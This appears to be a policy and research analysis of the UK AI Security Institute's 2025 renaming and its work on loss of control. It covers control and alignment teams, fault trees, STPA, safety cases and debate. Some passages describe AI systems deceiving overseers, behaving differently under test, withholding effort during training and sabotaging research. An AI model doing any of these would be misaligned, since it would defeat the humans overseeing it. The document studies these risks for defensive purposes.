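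In the institute's 2023 founding policy paper, the UK government argued that only governments could test AI on matters of national security, because testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. This argument is persuasive for chemical weapons, where a tester may need secret information to judge how dangerous an answer is. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because a university can study whether a model deceives its operators without access to state secrets.

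Two other arguments in the paper do apply. The government wanted the institute to focus on research that academia and industry could not or did not do, and it pointed out that outsiders had no way to verify the tests AI companies ran on their own systems. Companies have a commercial reason, which a public body lacks, to play down signs that their products resist instructions. Kyle had given reasons why somebody should do this work, and these arguments would have given him a reason why it should be the institute.

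In both the speech and the letter to Onwurah, Kyle used the line "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from" to justify testing models from every country. The line could also mean that harm from a model counts for as much as harm from a terrorist. Even that reading would not strengthen the case for treating loss of control as a security risk, because the line applies only to things already accepted as security risks, and whether loss of control is one is in dispute.

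### Whether the institute's work changed

Kyle also said in his defence that the institute's work "won't change". If so, he had little need to make a new argument for loss of control, since it was already in the remit.

On loss of control, the founding documents support him. It was among the first priorities for testing, and the government wrote in the 2023 policy paper that some experts feared a loss of control "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Kyle's most alarming sentence in Munich therefore had a precedent under the previous, Conservative government, though he presented the danger with more certainty and as his own view.

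The same documents contradict him on effects on society. Under that priority, the 2023 paper listed psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to trust in institutions and systemic discrimination. It suggested that the institute might build tools to analyse training data for bias. It also predicted that the priorities would expand as the institute grew, but ministers cut them instead.

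A defender of Kyle might reply that the institute could ignore bias and still pursue its mission, which was broader than any list. The paper defined that mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and allowed the institute to adjust its activities accordingly.

Kyle suggested another defence in an interview with ITN, reported by Brooksl. He said he was changing the name because he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He cited what he had seen in his six or seven months as technology secretary, when the institute was testing new models for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. On this account, "won't change" refers to the institute's daily practice rather than its founding plans. That may be more accurate, although the institute's review of its first year had listed impacts on society among the subjects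 of its tests. The interview gives little support to the claim about loss of control, because Kyle talked about dangerous capabilities and "challenging national security issues" but did not mention human control.

Some journalists saw the renaming as a break with the institute's founding purpose. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure and quoted the 2023 promise to explore every risk from bias to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute did depart from that promise on bias, but not on loss of control.

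### The political explanations

The government does not appear to have published any internal record of the decision, such as officials' advice to Kyle or meeting minutes, though papers released under freedom of information law may contain one. Kyle's letter to Onwurah is the closest to an official account, but he wrote it after the decision to justify it. Explanations that go beyond his stated reasons are inferences from timing and wording.

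The most common explanation is that ministers wanted to please the new US administration. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025 and quickly rescinded his predecessor's executive order setting guardrails for AI. On 11 February, in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Kyle took "safety" out of the institute's name three days later. The US news site Axios, citing sources, reported the change before it was announced and placed it in the context of Washington's retreat from safety as a primary goal. Meyer thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Trump.

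The wording supports this explanation more than the dates do. Vance's third point in Paris was that AI must remain free from "ideological bias" and that nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship. He also attacked European rules for policing "so-called misinformation". The British press release then ruled out exactly two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. Ruling out freedom of speech was odd, because the 2023 plan did not include it among its priorities for testing. The plan did include large-scale disinformation, which someone who shared Vance's outlook might well regard as a free speech issue. So the sentence in the press release reads more naturally as reassurance to Washington than as a description of work the institute was giving up. However, the two governments did not mean quite the same thing by "bias", since Vance was complaining of political slant and the British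 plans dealt largely with discrimination.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration seems at first to support the same reading, since the United States was the other notable country not to sign a text that 60 countries backed. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a denial from the prime minister's office: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave a peer almost the same explanation in a letter that July, adding that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the summit. Birtwistle found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed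 with.

If the official reason is true, Britain and the United States refused to sign on different grounds. British ministers found the text too vague about threats, while Vance objected to excessive regulation. The Law Gazette reported that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons". The renaming fits the British reason fairly well, because a government that wanted more attention to national security in Paris might want a security institute at home. It also fits a government looking for a respectable way to stay close to Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners.

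Some of the pressure to drop the word "safety" predated Trump's return. Axios reported that a congressional committee had passed a bipartisan bill in 2024 to set up a US "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Britain and the United States were partly aligned. According to Rachovitsa, the United States renamed its own institute in June 2025, and both countries proposed a new name for the international network of such institutes, but the network rejected it. The United States also took no part in the network's second and third joint tests of AI models, while Britain helped lead both.

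These explanations account well for the new name and the removal of bias from the remit, but not for the decision to keep loss of control, which would not have pleased Vance. Transformer quoted a post in which he dismissed the risks of AI as overstated or difficult to avoid, and Rachovitsa writes that US policy came to favour "demonstrable risks" over those it considered hypothetical. Loss of control was among the most hypothetical risks on the institute's list. Ministers might have left it out of the press release to avoid annoying Washington, but in that case Kyle would probably not have called it catastrophic on stage in Munich.

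### How the press read the new name

Several technology publications took "security" to mean cyber security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats. Ellen Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, saw "a definite shift" towards cyber security, though she reported Kyle's assurance that the work would stay the same. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said the institute was dropping bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cyber security and crime.

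The government used "security" to mean more than cyber security. Its first example in the press release was chemical and biological weapons, and child sexual abuse is not a cyber threat in the ordinary sense either. The mistake is understandable, because people who write about computers usually use "security" to mean keeping hackers out. Computing's phrase is odder, because crime committed with AI is one of the risks of AI. The first grant fund under the new name also went beyond cyber security. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and "oversight and control" of highly capable systems.

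Transformer's writer had read the renaming in the opposite way, as a return to catastrophic and existential risks. He was closer to the truth about the remit, which kept weapons and loss of control but dropped bias. His word "refocus" implies that ministers did something more for catastrophic risks, and there is little evidence of that. The partnership with the defence laboratory on dangerous science supports him, but the only new team was to study criminal misuse, and most of the crimes that ministers named, above all fraud, do not come close to threatening human survival. Catastrophic risks gained mainly because the institute no longer had to divide its attention between them and bias.

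### The critics on defence and bias

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried less about what ministers had removed than about what they might approve. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of frontier AI in defence. Models used there have cyber vulnerabilities, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. But she feared that "under the banner of security" AISI would examine these systems piecemeal or superficially and pass them before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, free of industry partnerships.

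Khlaaf and Kyle directly disagreed on that last point. In his written statement, Kyle described the institute's work as rooted in the strength of its partnerships with AI companies. The companies submit their models voluntarily, so an evaluator who offends them could lose access. Khlaaf did not mention loss of control, but her objection applies to it, because a test for deception has little value if the tester will not report bad results for fear of losing access.

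In the fuller statement that Say printed, Birtwistle called national security "an essential duty of any government" and fast action on criminal misuse laudable. But he objected to the "far narrower set of concerns", which left out AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He also claimed that the narrowing was out of step with what the public wanted, whereas Kyle had told the Munich audience that the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect of it. Neither man cited a survey in these statements.

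Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact told The Independent that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, it risked leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. The 2023 plan was for the institute to develop tools for examining training data.

The department replied that it dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This answers the charge that ministers had abandoned the subject altogether, but those programmes do not replace the work planned for the institute. Under the 2023 plan, government scientists, some with access to models before release, would test the most advanced systems for biased reasoning and publish what they could. Kyle did not name anyone to take over that job.

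## The research plans of March and May 2025

After Kyle told the public which risks the institute would study, its staff explained over the next few months how they planned to address them. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which the AI Security Institute posted on 11 March 2025, warned that AI's abilities were quickly outpacing the means of making it safe. It described this gap in the misuse of AI, in "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems", and in other effects that could destabilise society. The rest of the post covers technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in any of Kyle's four February texts.

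The plans assigned misuse and loss of control to different teams. A Safeguards Analysis team would study measures against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use them, and giving only vetted users access to the most advanced systems. These measures all assume that a well-meaning company controls its model and has to deal with hostile users. AISI was hiring for two teams to work on loss of control. The control team works on safety measures that should still hold if an AI system turns out to be misaligned, and tests whether they do. The alignment team works on systems that would not try to cause harm.

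The staff wanted both control and alignment research because they did not expect control to be enough for long. They believed that control stops working reliably above a certain level of capability, when the task becomes too hard for human auditors. Alignment research was meant for systems beyond that point.

In its review of its first year, AISI had promised to measure the danger of models resisting human control. In the post, it also announced that it would now "scale-up its work to conduct and fund technical research" on reducing the risks.

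### The Challenge Fund

Some of that money was already on offer. On 5 March the UK government had launched the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme that the institute would run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, which made the fund enough for 25 to 100 projects. Each shortlisted applicant would complete the proposal with one of the institute's researchers, so the institute could influence the research before paying for it.

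Granted AI, a directory of grants that reproduces the institute's description, lists the fund's fields as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Two of the four concern loss of control. The launch press release was less direct, but it called human oversight a priority and promised research into controls that would let people "reliably monitor and intervene" when AI systems operate autonomously. Hogarth said that aligning systems and keeping them under human oversight were two of the field's key open questions.

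The government still justified the fund mostly on economic grounds. Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, talked about protecting infrastructure and "removing barriers to adoption", and ministers expected safer AI to win public trust and so speed up its use. Kyle had opened his Munich speech with the same argument.

### Three criteria for choosing risks

On 6 May the institute published its whole programme. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff list what they study, how they study it and what they want to do next. They also explain how they choose, which Kyle had not done in February. They "draw on several factors", of which they name three:

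1. The risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
2. The most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse.
3. A research organisation backed by government is the best body to deliver solutions.

The staff do not apply these criteria to any particular risk. Loss of control, which is hypothetical and potentially enormous, makes a useful comparison with fraud, which happens every day.

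The first criterion concerns the harm a risk could do and includes no test of likelihood. Ministers had left open whether a serious risk has to be probable, and under this criterion it does not. Loss of control therefore qualifies easily, even for someone who thinks it unlikely. Fraud qualifies less clearly, because it is widespread and can be severe for the victim but rarely threatens the country's security. When the staff introduce their list of risks later in the agenda, they describe harm that is severe and widespread "and" threatens national security, where they had earlier written "or". Ordinary fraud would probably not meet this stricter version, but loss of control would, as long as security includes protection from harm that no enemy intends.

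Loss of control does best on the second criterion. The *International AI Safety Report* describes existing systems as unable to escape human control, so the danger depends almost entirely on more advanced ones. By contrast, a criminal can already write a convincing fraudulent email with a cheap model or without AI. Better AI could still help fraudsters, for example by imitating voices or running thousands of conversations at once, but AISI calls it "uncertain which areas of criminality are most likely to be scaled through AI".

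The third criterion is harder to apply to either risk. For fraud, the government has the police, their records and the power to prosecute, but much of the remedy depends on banks and the companies that train models to refuse criminal requests. For loss of control, the developers own the systems and decide which safety measures to use. Government can offer independence and, according to the institute's alignment team, coordination. The team argued that researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to make progress on, and neglect others that matter just as much. A public body can map the problems and pay people to work on the neglected ones. This is a reasonable argument for public money, although a large charity could do the same job.

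By these criteria, loss of control belongs on the list more clearly than fraud does. The criteria also provide a reason ministers never gave for leaving out bias: simple systems discriminate too, so the problem is not obviously worst in the most advanced AI. The same reasoning counts against including fraud, but fraud stayed on the list. AISI published no scores or weights, and the criteria may partly describe a list that staff and ministers had already settled.

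### Six domains, and where loss of control falls

The agenda divides AISI's research on specific risks into six domains:

- Cyber Misuse covers the use of AI in malicious activity on or through computer systems.
- Dual-use Science covers AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks and that people could turn to harmful ends.
- Criminal Misuse covers the use of AI in a range of crimes.
- Autonomous Systems covers "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" and "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight".
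- Societal Resilience covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society.
- Human Influence covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

No domain has the heading "loss of control", but the phrase appears in the passages on Autonomous Systems and Human Influence and in the description of the control team's work. AISI does not explain why it left the phrase out of the headings. The most likely reason is continuity, since its review of 2024 had already listed "autonomous agent capabilities" among the subjects of its tests.

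The definition of Autonomous Systems covers two cases. In one, a person misuses an AI system and then cannot contain the consequences. In the other, no one needs to intend any harm. Grouping them makes sense because similar methods may stop a runaway system, whoever started it. The grouping also made the category easier to defend under a security mandate, since one case involves a wrongdoer, though the staff do not give this as a reason.

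Unlike Bengio and colleagues' definition, neither half requires that people have no clear way to regain control, so the domain is wider than loss of control in this respect. An AI agent that deleted a company's records while nobody was watching would fall within the domain even if the company then switched the agent off. The team's problem statement narrows the domain again, to models that could "autonomously cause catastrophic harms". The team wants to know whether systems are aligned well enough not to attempt such harm, or controlled well enough that they could not cause it.

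AISI placed the research closest to the passive route to loss of control outside the domain, under Societal Resilience, which it described as a new activity for 2025. Its staff planned to track "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" and the dangers of building AI into critical national infrastructure. Kyle had cited AI in infrastructure as a reason to take risks from the models themselves seriously, but in the agenda AISI assigned that concern to a team that studies society rather than to the one that tests models for autonomy.

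The Human Influence team was studying deception with a game in which one player chats with another and tries to work out the other's gender. The second player is told either to be honest or to deceive. People and chatbots can take either role, so the researchers can compare how well chatbots lie and how well they detect lies. AISI calls these behaviours "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", since a system that could not mislead anyone would be much less able to escape supervision.

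Reporters could find loss of control more easily in this document than in the February press release. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* mentioned keeping AI under human control alongside cyber-attacks in its opening sentence. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, called it a "crucial risk area" in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Both articles quoted Kyle as saying that the agenda showed how the institute was protecting national security and laying a secure foundation for the benefits of AI, with no mention of human control.

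The agenda is also more open about autonomy than about weapons. The staff write that the work is too sensitive for them to publish all their methods and aims. They leave out the details of Dual-use Science entirely but describe their plans for Autonomous Systems at length. Outside researchers could therefore examine and criticise the work on loss of control, which partly answers the worry that a security body would keep it all secret.

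### Mapping the risk

There are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to count, so the Autonomous Systems team began with methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have to anticipate accidents. It named two methods, fault tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards to its causes. For example, a hospital operating theatre loses power only if both the mains supply and the backup generator fail. The generator fails if it has no fuel or if its starter motor is broken. Engineers draw this as an upside-down tree, with the accident at the top and a symbol for "and" or "or" wherever it branches.

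They can then assign probabilities to the failures. If the hospital finds the tank empty on one day in 100 and the starter broken on one day in 100, the generator is out of action on about one day in 50. If the mains also fails on one day in 100, the theatre will lose all power about once in 5,000 days. This assumes that the failures are independent. If a flood could reach both the mains cable and the generator, the real risk would be much higher.

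STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, even if every part of the system works. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, showing the orders each part receives and the feedback it returns. The last step is to consider how each order could be unsafe, for example by coming too late, and work out what could cause that.

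At a level crossing, for example, the loss is a death and the hazard is a car on the track when a train arrives. A computer lowers the barrier when a sensor detects a train and raises it when the train has passed. If a second train is coming from the other direction, the order to raise the barrier is unsafe. The sensor, the computer and the barrier have all done what their designers intended, so a search for broken parts would find nothing wrong.

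STPA suits AI for the same reason. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard, and that it can appear in the diagram either as the thing people control or as the controller of something else. The paper does not cover misalignment, and it describes it as an open question whether the method would work for AGI.

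*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that fault trees fit the subject less well. Fault tree analysis traces an accident to failures of individual parts and assumes that an identifiable event set it off. When control is lost gradually, there may be no such event, as with the lender whose staff slowly stop reading an AI system's recommendations.

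The probability of losing control is also hard to estimate. A cyber-security analyst can divide an attack into standard steps and estimate the chance of each from decades of records. Carlucci and colleagues write that loss-of-control researchers have no agreed set of steps and no precedent for catastrophic loss of control, and that their tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing figures. The team at AISI could still draw a fault tree to see what might go wrong, but would have had little basis for calculating how often.

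Carlucci and colleagues also analysed a whole system, modelling an imaginary AI company on the safety rules that real ones have published and looking for gaps in the chain of responsibility. The published rules provided for pausing or restricting an AI system and for reporting incidents, but did not name anyone to do either. They gave someone the authority to extend a system's use before an audit but named no one who could cut it back. The companies may well have such people and not mention them. Still, no test of a model, however good, would have raised these questions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts would plausibly diagram the system differently and find other hazards.

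### From a map to tests

A map of possible accidents includes abilities a system would need to cause them. To find out how close existing models were to having these abilities, the team broke each dangerous ability into smaller ones that it could test separately. It arranged these in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point.

A harmless example is an AI assistant that books holidays without help. It has to use websites, keep to a budget and recover when a booking fails. Using websites requires reading a page and filling in a form, and keeping to a budget also requires reading a page. In the graph, arrows run from "read a page" to both "use websites" and "keep to a budget", so the researchers need to test that skill only once. If models can already do everything except recover from failed bookings, the graph shows that recovery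 is the skill to watch.

The institute tests the component abilities separately in simulated websites and networks, before and after companies release their models. By May it had built 50 tasks on autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself without help, and it promised to publish the results. This method gives early warning because models can improve at individual abilities before any model can combine them all. But it depends on the researchers having identified every ability involved, and a model that passes each test may still fail when it has to combine the abilities over several days.

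These tests measure what a model can do. The team also planned to study propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice, including whether it is inclined to preserve itself or undermine the people in charge. This was the second of the two questions on which the experts had disagreed in January. Propensity is harder to test than capability, because the behaviour that matters may be very rare and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The staff acknowledged that they would need new techniques to detect behaviour with "a low but non-zero probability".

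### Safety cases

The institute turned to safety cases to judge whether a system is safe enough to use, because maps and tests alone do not establish this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Developers usually prepare one before a major decision, and the practice is common in nuclear power and aviation.

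A hotel owner might make a safety case for a new lift. The main claim is that the lift is safe for up to eight guests at a time. Two smaller claims support it, that the cable can carry the weight and that the brakes will hold if the cable snaps. The evidence is test certificates for the cable and the brakes. If the hotel starts using the lift to move pianos, the safety case no longer applies, because it only covered carrying guests.

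AISI's researchers and their co-authors used the same form to write "sketches" for AI systems that did not yet exist. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) places these sketches on a scale of increasing capability. For weak systems, a developer can argue that the system is unable to do serious harm, and for stronger ones, that safety measures would prevent it. For the strongest, both arguments may fail, and the developer has to show that the system would not do serious harm even though it could. AISI had already contributed to sketches of the first two kinds. This paper, written entirely by AISI researchers, was the first detailed sketch of the third.

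In a sketch, researchers write out the whole argument as if the necessary science existed, then look for unsupported claims. Buhl and colleagues leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagrams blank. Each blank is a research task that the institute can offer to an outside specialist who has never worked on AI safety. The sketch is a plan for research and does not certify that any system is safe.

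*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for borrowing the name of an engineering practice without enough of its substance. In established industries, a safety case accompanies a system through its whole life and affects how engineers design it. Alignment safety cases, according to the paper, are mostly written after development to justify deployment. This criticism would be serious if a company used such a document to win approval for a finished product, but it applies less to the institute's sketches, which came years before the systems they describe and were meant to guide the research that would shape them. However, the sketch on debate deals mainly with one danger, an AI that works as a researcher and sabotages its employer's work, and an engineer would want a list of all the hazards first. The team's use of STPA could help to produce that list.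 *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a study from outside the institute, applied the method to the scenario in an existing sketch and reported that it could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

### Why alignment research began with honesty

In the agenda, the staff wrote that no known method could reliably prevent sufficiently capable AI from getting round safeguards and causing harm. They saw the remaining question as whether people could stop such systems from attempting harm at all. Kyle had linked loss of control to AGI, while the alignment team looked further ahead to "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

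The team chose honesty as its first goal. The AI Security Institute's alignment researchers gave their reasons the next day on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. A deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need, and many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, and could use it for further alignment research without fearing that it would spoil the results. The researchers also thought honesty would be easier to make progress on than other aims, because it is relatively easy to define and sometimes possible to check.

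The team recognised that an honest AI researcher could still be wrong. The debate sketch demands more than ordinary honesty, because Buhl and colleagues define an honest system as one that gives correct answers. A doctor who sincerely gives a mistaken diagnosis would fail that test. The team listed a better formal definition of honesty among its open problems, since a weaker requirement might be easier to meet.

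### Scalable oversight and debate

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which works only when people can judge correctly. For example, someone who speaks no Japanese can reward a translator for sounding fluent but not for being accurate, so the translator will learn to sound more fluent. Researchers call this problem "scalable oversight", meaning how to give correct feedback on work that people cannot easily judge.

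The institute's preferred approach was debate, which Geoffrey Irving, one of its research directors, had proposed with colleagues in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. This is meant to make telling the truth the best way to win, because a capable opponent will expose a lie.

The human judge does not have to follow the whole argument. Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge design is safe, and the calculations run to 500 pages. One says the design is safe, and the other replies that the wind figure on page 212 is wrong. The first defends the figure, and the two narrow the dispute to a single multiplication, which the judge can check with a calculator.

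A complete debate would cover every possible argument and reply, which would take far too long, so the two systems follow only one path through them. Buhl and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. Each game follows only one of an enormous number of possible sequences of moves, yet between strong players the result is good evidence of which moves were best. Skilled debaters should likewise anticipate where each line of argument leads and choose the strongest.

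One encouraging theoretical result is that debate can settle any question in the complexity class NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. NEXP includes problems so hard that the time needed to check a proposed solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The judge needs only polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. Real AI systems do not have unlimited computing power, so the result shows what debate could do in principle.

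When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong, so that neither system can find the error in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Under the older rules, the honest debater could not win because it could not point to the flaw. AISI's researchers were developing new rules, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true without having to find the error. The researchers designed the rewards so that an obfuscated argument should lose.

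The new rules also assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the final answer. A chain of 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, has about a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout. If each step has a 99.5 per cent chance instead, the figure for the whole chain drops below 1 per cent. An estimator could easily confuse 99.9 with 99.5 per cent. On unstable questions like this one, the debate is meant to return no answer, which is safe but does not help anyone who needs one.

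By May 2025, experiments had shown that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. They had not shown the same improvement when debaters and judges had much the same information. The institute planned its own trials with people and with existing AI systems.

### What an asymptotic guarantee would prove

The team wanted mathematical backing for the claim that a system trained by debate would be honest. It called this an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that the system will have a stated property if a process such as training has converged, or settled down.

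A proof about debate would establish what follows if training succeeds, and experiments would have to show that it had succeeded. Similarly, if an exam's marking scheme is proven to award full marks only for true answers, then any student who gets full marks has told the truth throughout. We would still need other evidence to know whether a given student will get full marks.

The team presented this as a middle way between experiments on current models, whose results may not carry over to much more capable ones, and a full formal proof that a system obeys its specification, which may be too hard to achieve.

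Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could expect a higher reward by changing its approach.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases, written ε′.
3. Further training while people use the system keeps the fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε.
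4. In the setting where it works, a system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The guarantee is mainly the second claim, and the first claim is that its condition is met. The fourth matters because even a good guarantee allows some errors. If ε were one in 1,000, a system that gave a million answers could be wrong 1,000 times. Those mistakes might do little damage if they were random, but a sufficiently advanced system might be able to control where they occurred, and Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume the worst outcome from each.

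They therefore limit their argument to what they call a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has few means of affecting the outside world. If ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training objective, the total loss after T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. For example, if a decision can cost at most £10 and training takes place every 100 decisions, ρk is £1,000. Ignoring a constant factor, the average loss is then at most £1 per decision after a million decisions and 10p after 100 million.

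The sum also shows where the argument stops applying. If one decision could shut down a power grid, ρ would be enormous and the average would not be reassuring. Kyle's warning about catastrophe was about such cases. Buhl and colleagues discuss how to extend their approach to high-stakes settings, but offer only early ideas.

### What was missing

The first claim has the largest gap. Training can appear to have settled when the system has not tried, possibly on purpose, a strategy that would have earned it more reward. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that this has not happened, which they call an exploration guarantee, but they write that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one.

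They expected human judges to be another of the hardest problems. Judges' random mistakes even out over training, but shared prejudices and errors of reasoning do not, and a system could learn to exploit them. They had no evidence to enter in the diagram for the stability assumption.

On LessWrong, the researchers said they were "currently far from" being able to write safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees, and Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from their sketch. The researchers did claim to have turned a vague worry into a set of well-defined problems, with enough of them to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

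A reader who commented on the LessWrong post did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the team had found problems that were useful beyond it. One of the researchers agreed that it was important that some of the ideas did not depend on debate. This is a fair defence of the programme, because even if debate failed, a way of detecting whether training had really settled down would be valuable to anyone who trains AI by reward. Scalable oversight, including debate, later became one of the research areas of the Alignment Project, a larger grant programme led by the institute.

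### Partners and methods compared with cyber and crime

| | Cyber Misuse | Criminal Misuse | Autonomous Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners named | National Cyber Security Centre, Laboratory for AI Security Research | Home Office, national security bodies, law enforcement | AI developers, the wider research community, the institute's own cyber team |
| How staff map the risk | Attack scenarios that they draw up with cyber experts | Ways in which criminals might use AI to harm UK citizens | Fault trees, STPA and safety case sketches |
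| Tests by May 2025 | More than 80 automated tests, plus questioning by experts | Whether models comply with criminal requests | Separate tests of the parts of a dangerous ability |
| Planned comparison | Less skilled people with AI against similar people with only the internet | AI models against people using internet search | None of this kind |

For cyber-attacks and crime, the institute could turn to public bodies that already dealt with the problem, but it named no such body for Autonomous Systems. The team relied on regular discussions with frontier developers and researchers to learn which control measures existed or were being developed. In February Kyle had named no partner for loss of control, and by May the institute's closest partners were the companies whose systems it was testing. An undated advertisement for the control team, which uses the institute's new name, describes research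 partnerships with these companies as a significant part of the job. It lists "the possibility of loss of control" directly after weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, as a risk "with security implications".

The dependence is hard to avoid, because only the companies have the most advanced models and know how those models are supervised. But it makes Khlaaf's objection to industry partnerships more pressing for loss of control than for crime, where the Home Office and the police can tell the institute if a company's account looks wrong.

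The methods differ because the research questions differ. In research on misuse, staff want to know how much AI adds to what a person could already do. They can give one group an AI model and another only the internet, and see which group gets further. The crime team had also compiled a large set of requests for help with crimes, run them on various models and used another model to grade the replies as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. The staff admitted that this tested only single written exchanges.

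Tests for misuse can compare a criminal who has a model's help with one who doesn't, but there is no such baseline for a system that acts on its own. A high refusal rate also proves little, because a model that refuses every request for help with embezzlement may have learned either good values or what its examiners like to see. The institute had some evidence on what models could do without supervision, and that spring it published the first detailed results from its replication tests.

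The advertisement also lists a control team of 11 researchers, one of the few figures for the size of the effort. The institute has published no comparable figure for its cyber or crime teams, so it is unclear whether loss of control was receiving more or less of its attention than the risks ministers had put first.

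## How ministers and the security services described the risk from July to December 2025

AISI's researchers had written loss of control into their plans by May 2025 and had two teams to work on it. Ministers were slower to mention it. In July, Feryal Clark, then the junior minister for AI, answered three written questions about the institute or the risks of AI without using the phrase. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), she told an MP that AISI gave governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", but did not say which risks. The second question was whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. She did not mention the institute, although the government had said in January that it intended to make AISI a statutory body.

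An MP also asked what the government was doing to make people aware of AI's risks. In her answer of 24 July, Clark pointed to the institute and to two government documents from June, the National Security Strategy and an analysis of long-term risks. She said the analysis covers misuse, disruption to society and the economy, and AI "outpacing safety measures", the last of which was her closest reference to loss of control.

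### The Alignment Project

Six days later ministers announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put its first budget at over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors were to back start-ups. The other funders included Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute. Kyle said that the research would keep the technology "behaving in our interests" and that such work had been at the heart of the institute "since day one", although AISI had still been hiring for its alignment team in March. Like the Challenge Fund, the project had an economic purpose, because ministers saw distrust as one of the largest barriers to the use of AI. Geoffrey Irving,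 by then the institute's chief scientist, described the danger more bluntly: "Misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million and that Microsoft joined too. The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round.

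### RAND's study of preparedness

The Alignment Project was meant to prevent loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published on the same day, dealt with what to do if prevention fails. It was written for RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, and according to the House of Lords Library, the British government commissioned it. RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its clients' opinions, so the recommendations are advice to the government, not its policy.

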